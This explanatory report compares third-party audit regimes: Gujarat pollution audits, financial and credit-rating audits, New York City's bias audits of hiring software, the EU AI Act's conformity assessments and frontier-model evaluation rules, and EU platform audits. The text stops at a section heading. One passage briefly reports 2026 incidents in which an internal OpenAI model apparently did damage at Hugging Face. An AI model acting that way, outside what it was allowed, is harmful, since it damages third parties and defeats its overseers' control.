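The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but kept their old rules, partly because they had no outside auditors already in place. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. One clause still mentions audits that a company itself assigns, so it is unclear how far the requirement reaches. Researchers will not be able to study the results for some time, because the government chose the agency that will register auditors only in March 2026, according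 to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*.

### Financial auditors after Enron

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of when they published, the audited party hired its own auditor. The auditing of company accounts is the best-known example. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying their auditors but tried to make the auditors more independent.

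The act took the choice of auditor away from executives and gave it to an audit committee of independent directors. These directors owe duties to the shareholders, but they are still part of the company. The act also limited the other services an audit firm could sell to a client.

Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms periodically. Congress required only that the partner in charge of an audit hand over to a colleague at regular intervals. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied this rule in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using confidential data from 2008 to 2014. According to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer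 a partner stayed, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped. These results are discouraging for rotation, but they are weak evidence about random assignment, because the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

The act's counterpart to the back-check is inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every year, its inspectors review a selection of audits at the largest audit firms and publish the share with serious deficiencies, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) credits pressure from these inspections with substantial improvement over two decades. The deficiency rate at the four biggest firms was 26 percent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

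The post's author doubts that audits improved that much in a year. The earlier trend suggested a rate between 14 and 17 percent, and chance alone would produce such a drop about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The author speculates that the inspectors may have become more lenient or their superiors may have struck out findings, but the law keeps the process confidential. Audit committees are better placed than the public to find out, because audit firms may show them the draft findings. Still, even a long-running published series can lose much of its value once readers suspect the inspectors.

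### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and most of them charge the borrower. Before the financial crisis, they gave high ratings to many complex securities built from loans that later went bad. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the fee influences ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that borrowers pay with one that investors pay. Their ratings differed most for companies that probably brought the borrower-paid agency more business.

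The remedies for credit ratings were milder than Gujarat's. In 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front. A borrower could no longer withhold the fee from an agency whose rating disappointed it, but it could still take its next bond elsewhere. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. The two studies help show why reform was needed, but they tested neither remedy. Because borrowers still chose the agency, the Gujarat results give little reason to expect much from either one.

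### What an AI audit would need

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on this kind of evidence and recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them, and that a public board oversee them. For Gujarat's results to hold for AI, such a scheme would need several things that the pollution board already had.

Random assignment would need enough auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and more of them wanted the work than it could use. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the pool of qualified people in AI is small and that excluding everyone with ties to the industry might leave too few. If only three firms can do the job, random draws will soon send each back to a developer it has already audited. Changing auditors often would also be wasteful, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. For complex work of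 this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

The fee would have to be high enough to pay for a thorough audit, and the developer could not control the auditor's future income. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that payment should not depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act also has rules on payment. But a fixed fee removes only part of the pressure on the auditor if the developer decides whom to hire next year.

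Back-checks may be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, two engineers could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. There is no comparable agreed measurement for most of AI's dangerous capabilities. A second team could still rerun some of the auditor's tests if the developer kept the same version of the model and gave both teams the same access. Back-checks would also have to cover a larger share of audits. If each audit has a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, an auditor with dozens of plants expects frequent checks, but an auditor that examines one AI developer a year would wait five years on average for its first. With so few developers, a regulator could recheck every audit.

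Finally, someone has to act on a bad report. The board had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the study, so owners knew it was willing to impose heavy penalties. They also knew it was lenient with small violations, and plants just over the limit made no measurable effort to clean up. A developer that expects only a small fine could likewise receive an honest, unfavorable audit and release its model anyway.

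## New York City's Local Law 144: outside bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias. The city was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The duty falls on the deployer, here the employer, so the law is a test of whether private auditors can replace government inspectors in checking individual applications. Few employers have published an audit. Unlike Gujarat's pollution board, which knew which plants needed an audit, the city has no list of employers that need one, so it can't tell how many of the employers that haven't published an audit should have.

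### What employers must do

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or pick people for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains the other duties. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation, but the employer does not have to offer everyone a human alternative to the tool.

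Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program for ranking applicants. One interviews the top 20, and the other says its recruiters give more weight to experience than to the ranking. Only the first needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and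 practitioners, concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

The employer can pick any auditor that meets the city's test of independence, since DCWP does not approve auditors. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, because that would disqualify every paid auditor. A vendor may arrange one audit for many of its customers.

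### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is a short calculation. For a tool that selects people,

selection rate = applicants the tool advances ÷ applicants in the group

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate.

The auditor works this out by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. These figures come from an example in DCWP's rule:

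| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, because an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one does not rule out illegal discrimination. If the tool in the example had advanced 161 Black applicants instead of 170, the ratio would have been just below 0.8.

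Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

The ratio can also mislead when a group is small, because one person can change it a lot. In the first example the tool advanced seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more would have made it 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids meaningless ratios. The published summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, auditors had omitted a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous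 applicants.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview far fewer than half of its applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The official ratio is 1.0, which means no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

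Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. DCWP's first example leaves out 250 of them. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it had advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated such bounds for published audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Assuming the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, 28 percent could have been. The audits therefore often could not rule out bias, though this does not show that the tools were biased.

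The required audit does not cover age or disability. It also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good workers, and a tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.

### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices at 391 employers. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. In the final count, 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sampled employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for shops or warehouses.

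These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found nothing might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding an audit. It might even have complied by emailing its notices or by posting the audit on a page the students never reached. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When they surveyed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law provides no formal way to challenge that claim.

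Employers probably publish audit results selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they published were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

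Gerchick and colleagues later found less favorable results in a larger collection of 116 audits published by early November 2024, 53 percent of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, some of them for very small groups. They also show that some employers publish unfavorable numbers. But all 116 audits came from only 31 organizations, some of them vendors. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

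### What the auditors had to work with

Auditors depend on employers and vendors for the data they need to calculate ratios, and Groves and colleagues found that auditors had great difficulty getting it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who depends on the client's goodwill can't easily insist on any of these.

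The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit described the employer that had posted it. An employer with a harsh cut-off score could publish an audit based largely on records from more lenient employers.

If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so its ratios don't measure how the tool treats applicants. In Gujarat, engineers repeated part of the auditors' work, but nobody routinely does so in New York, so a careless audit can stay on an employer's website for a year.

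### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received hardly any. It had none by September 2024, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service for *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), puts the total for the full two years at two. One reason was that complaints made through the city's 311 telephone line often didn't get through. State auditors made 12 test calls about hiring tools, and nine never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits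 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

A better telephone line for complaints would probably bring in only a few more, because rejected candidates learn about the software from the employer's notice. An employer that ignores the audit requirement has little reason to send that notice.

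DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 are only potential violations, but a gap that wide suggests that the department's staff lacked either the time or the skill to check the audits.

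All 32 companies were on the list because researchers at Cornell or the American Civil Liberties Union had already found their audits, so DCWP's review could not find an employer that had never hired an auditor. The state's auditors looked for such employers by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that use or sell hiring tools.

### The city's reply and the case for the law

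DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, give the fullest account of the reply. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, get technical help, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

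The department may be right that most employers comply. If few employers let software dominate their hiring decisions, few need audits, and the 23 that told Wright and colleagues they were exempt may all have been correct. But the department waited for complaints and received two, so it would have seen little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

It is also unclear what the current law allows DCWP to do. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's office found that the law allows proactive enforcement, but that DCWP rarely uses it. If Wright and colleagues are right, the City Council would have to amend the law before DCWP could investigate proactively.

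Wright and colleagues criticize the law but also make a good case for it. They think it is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One company told them that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Nobody knows whether its applicants there are better off, because human recruiters can be biased too and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions. The law has also created a market for auditors and made information about some hiring tools public for the first time.

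Enforcement may get tougher. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. In an autumn speech, Levine stressed the enforcement of existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But the department also has to deal with hidden fees, personalized prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Meanwhile, the City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

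### Finding the employers that never hire an auditor

An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit if it publishes the audit. If it doesn't publish, it risks a fine of up to $547,500 a year, but only if DCWP notices. If the employer puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, the expected fine is at most about $550, almost certainly less than the price of the audit. Its lawyers may well advise against publishing, and they can usually argue that the tool is exempt anyway.

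More auditors or better-trained ones would not change this calculation, because the employer never contacts one. Private auditors spared the city from testing hiring software, but the city still had to find out who was using it and made little effort to do so.

Two proposed changes would make that search easier. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with DCWP before using a tool. With both changes, an employer that used ranking software without appearing in the register would be breaking the law, and DCWP could determine this without studying how the employer's recruiters make decisions.

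The department would still need to learn who uses the software. Vendors have this information, and there are far fewer vendors than employers. Gerchick and colleagues counted 22 vendors in their whole collection. Local Law 144 puts no duties on vendors, largely because most are based outside the city's jurisdiction. A state or federal law could require vendors to hand over their customer lists, and a small office could then compare those lists with the register.

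## The EU AI Act: outside checks for a few systems, self-assessment for most

New York's law puts no duties on the vendors of hiring software, but the European Union's AI Act does. It applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, which it calls a *provider*, even if the company has no office in Europe (marked-up text of the Act, Osborne Clarke, 2026). Providers of the riskier systems must assess them before sale and, for most uses, enter them in an EU database, so the authorities should have the kind of list that New York lacks. But most providers will do the assessment themselves.

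### Four tiers of use, and separate rules for models

The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It classes a longer list of uses as high-risk, such as sorting job applications and scoring exams. For some other systems, it requires only disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into the remaining level and needs no assessment. General-purpose models have their own chapter because the risk levels classify uses, and these models can be used for almost anything.

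| Tier | Example | Who assesses it before sale | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody, since selling it is illegal | February 2, 2025 (December 2, 2026 for AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material) |
| High-risk because of its use | Ranking job applicants | The provider, except for some biometric systems | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product | Safety software in surgical robots | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |
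| Transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | Nobody | August 2, 2026, with four extra months for older generators to mark their output |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Nobody | No assessment |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

The two high-risk dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. A *harmonized standard* puts a legal requirement in terms an engineer can check, and the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, the European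 standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

The high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on sale before the new dates until their design changes significantly. A vendor can keep selling new copies of the old version. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030.

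### From the drawing board to the market

A high-risk system goes through six steps:

1. The provider works out whether its system is on the high-risk list. It may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow clerical task.
2. It builds the system to meet the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.
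3. It writes technical documentation and sets up a quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product.
4. Somebody checks the system and the paperwork against the requirements. EU law calls this a *conformity assessment*.
5. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on toys and appliances, and registers the system.
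6. It monitors the system in use and reports serious incidents. A substantial modification sends the system back to the fourth step.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that claims the exemption in the first step must write down its reasons, register the system anyway and show the reasons to any national authority that asks. The Omnibus shortened the register entry but kept the requirement to register. In New York, by contrast, employers that considered themselves exempt left no record.

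The fourth step has two versions. Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and documentation, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It also confirms that it developed the AI system as the documents describe. Nobody outside the company has to read any of this before the product goes on sale.

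The other version involves a *notified body*, a private certifier that an EU country has authorized. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the documentation and can have full access to the training and testing data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own. It can also access the trained model, including the parameters, but only after trying every other reasonable way to verify compliance. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. A provider that fails because of its training data must retrain the system before applying again.

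### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the high-risk list, and the company cannot claim the exemption because its software profiles people. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, high-risk uses other than biometrics go through internal control, a form of self-assessment. This covers hiring, education, credit, policing and migration.

The company would therefore test its own ranking for bias, decide whether the results are acceptable, and explain to employers how a recruiter can overrule the software. New York's audit consists mostly of impact ratios for sex and race, while the EU company must also consider accuracy, security and the risk to other groups, such as disabled applicants. But the EU company needs no outside auditor and doesn't have to publish its figures. Rebuilding the product around a different language model would probably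 be a substantial modification, and the company would assess the new version itself too.

A job seeker would have to rely on the national authority to ask for the file. The authority at least knows which company to ask. Unlike employers in New York, the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its customers give the ranking little weight.

### A face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that picks out banned fans in a stadium crowd. This is remote biometric identification, which belongs to the only group of listed high-risk uses for which the Act may require a check by a notified body. (Software that only confirms someone's identity, as when a phone unlocks, is not in the group.) Other laws, especially on data protection, may forbid the stadium to use the software at all.

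A provider that has fully applied harmonized standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Most standards are unfinished, so every such provider would need one today. Once the standards are complete, the outside check will be optional for providers that fully apply them.

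A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them and pays the fee. It must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another, which stops it from trying several at once. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the provider has no choice of assessor, because the public body that supervises such systems acts as the notified body.

Products such as medical devices follow their own product laws, which often already require a notified body. The Omnibus makes clear that adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use one. It also moved machinery from the AI Act's procedure to the separate law on machines.

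### The breast implants that a notified body certified

This kind of certification has failed with medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that it had hired. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

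TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never looked at the company's business records or had an implant tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for damages, arguing that it would have discovered PIP's deception if it had checked delivery notes and invoices.

In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim. In 2020, however, the German court accepted in another PIP case that a negligent notified body could in principle owe damages. A Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Certifiers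 could therefore be held liable, but victims waited more than a decade to learn this.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made inspections tougher. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year, visit unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples. National and EU experts jointly inspect the notified bodies. These changes address the way PIP deceived its inspectors, and the sample tests resemble Gujarat's back-checks. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, though. The stricter rules also created a backlog of devices awaiting certification, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to move to the new rules.

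The AI Act copies only some of this. Its notified bodies carry out "periodic audits" and may enter the provider's premises and run further tests, but Annex VII doesn't specify how often they must visit or require surprise visits. A software provider could commit the equivalent of PIP's fraud by having one version certified and selling another. A certifier could check for this cheaply by buying the product as an ordinary customer and repeating the certification tests, but the Act doesn't require it to.

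In a few cases, the Omnibus has the Commission, rather than the provider, appoint the outside certifier. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, now supervises systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. If such a system needs outside certification, the Commission appoints a notified body to act on its behalf and can remove it immediately for poor performance. The provider pays the notified body directly. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's reformed audits than anything else in the Act, but it will mostly apply to biometric systems from a few large companies.

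### Outside evaluators for the largest models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, explains one way to do this. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

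The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who led its drafting in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Developers may show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. This outside testing is part of the full risk assessment they must complete before putting a model on the market. California requires developers only to disclose whether outsiders took part. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the European duty as a welcome response to longstanding concerns about the companies.

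The Code gives evaluators fairly generous access. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, see its internal workings and written reasoning. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, as well as enough computing power and engineering help. Developers may not store or analyze the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

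There are two exceptions. Under the first, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its own comparison shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The new model must not create any materially different danger, its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no other known reason to think it riskier. A developer's most capable new model should rarely qualify, but a smaller, cheaper version of an old one often will.

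The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer may go ahead without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this exception could apply often. It also gives developers a reason to offer unattractive terms, since doing so makes the search more likely to fail. The AI Office can watch for this because developers must explain to it why they used no outside evaluator.

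The developer appoints the evaluator and decides whether a risk is acceptable, even when the evaluator reports a serious danger. The Decoder reported that the first draft named the AI Office among the outside testers, which would have involved a public body in testing before release. The final text does not name the office as a tester.

The signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the website AI for Less Suffering, which reproduces extracts from the Commission's list. Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the evaluation duty. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It still has to comply with the Act, but it never promised to use outside evaluators.

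### The AI Office's powers and its first cases

As a backstop to the Code, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer has no say in which experts are appointed. The Omnibus adds a similar power to appoint outside experts and auditors for the AI systems that the Office supervises, and in those cases lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

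Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can respond to a bad result by restricting access to the model and fining its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue therefore risks a fine of up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

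The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency.

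The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as a first test of the rules. The Office sent its requests after finding the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, and it asked about external evaluation as well as security and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the Euronews report.

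Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is probably that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, while the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for OpenAI's internal use. The Commission has sounded confident, and Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases. None of these accounts mentions a fine or an evaluation by the Office, so its strongest powers are still untested.

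### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU already requires some technology companies to be audited. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether each company meets its duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

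The platform chooses the auditor, subject to some limits. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year. The same firm may do the audits for up to ten years. Auditors have a right to access the data and premises they need. If the verdict is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so, and it must later publish the report.

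The first reports came out in late 2024, and several auditors found that their clients had broken some of the rules. Auditors hired by Gujarat's factories rarely reported so honestly. Publication may help, because a regulator or researcher can compare an auditor's report with what the platform visibly does. A cynical explanation is that auditors can report a failure without losing the client, because a negative finding leads to recommendations rather than an automatic fine. Nobody has systematically repeated the auditors' work, so the number of failures they miss is unknown.

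The standard is also vague. A platform auditor has to judge whether measures against risks such as election manipulation are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Two competent auditors could easily disagree, and a platform would have reason to hire the more forgiving one.

The Commission has also had to run its own investigations despite the audits. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, before the first audits were finished, and fined the company €120 million two years later. Under the Omnibus, authorities overseeing AI built into the largest platforms will nevertheless look first at the platform's risk assessments and audits, although the AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

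### Too much trust or too much paperwork

While the Act was being drafted, consumer groups, including the European umbrella organization BEUC, objected that it would let companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. A vendor of hiring software has the same conflict of interest as the developer of a frontier model, and the people its software rejects cannot choose a different vendor.

Defenders of the Act reply that internal control still constrains providers, who must keep a file that an authority can demand and who face fines if the file is false or the system falls short. Product certifiers also had little experience with AI, so lawmakers limited their role at first. The Commission can extend outside certification to the other high-risk uses without new legislation, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

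The argument about fines depends on national authorities being willing and able to ask for the files. The Omnibus gives their late arrival as one reason for the delay, and New York's experience shows how little happens when an enforcer waits for complaints. But requiring a notified body to check every hiring tool would not clearly be better. If vendors chose and paid the certifiers, as PIP did, the Gujarat results suggest that many certificates would be unreliable, and small vendors would still have to pay for them.

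Other critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, think the Act overregulates and already demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Her criticism of the delay is largely fair, since the main requirements for a hiring tool will be nearly the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026.

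The Omnibus did reduce some of the burden. It extends the simpler documentation already allowed for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, and it narrows the definition of a safety component so that software for convenience or efficiency counts as high-risk only if its failure would endanger someone. Missing standards also added to the burden, because companies were preparing to meet requirements that nobody had yet translated into engineering terms. Finished standards would make compliance cheaper and let makers of face-recognition systems do without a notified body.

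## Testing before release: a government agency or a supervised industry body

The EU's AI Office has strong powers to evaluate models but little record of using them. Britain and the United States each have a government body that has tested frontier models before release since 2024, but neither body can require developers to submit their models. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both want the United States to have a central tester that can keep a dangerous model off the market. They disagree about whether it should be a government agency or a body that the industry pays for and the government supervises.

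Under either design, the tester would examine a few models before they spread into thousands of products, and existing regulators and courts would deal with the products. Suppose ten developers each release four covered models a year, and each model takes ten testers a month. That is 400 person-months of work a year, enough for about 33 full-time testers. Checking one AI use at every American firm that has one would take roughly 27,000 inspectors. The actual number of testers would be higher than 33 because someone also has to design the tests, but a government could afford many times that number. The difficulty is finding people with the right skills and getting the models to them.

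### Two government testers that cannot insist

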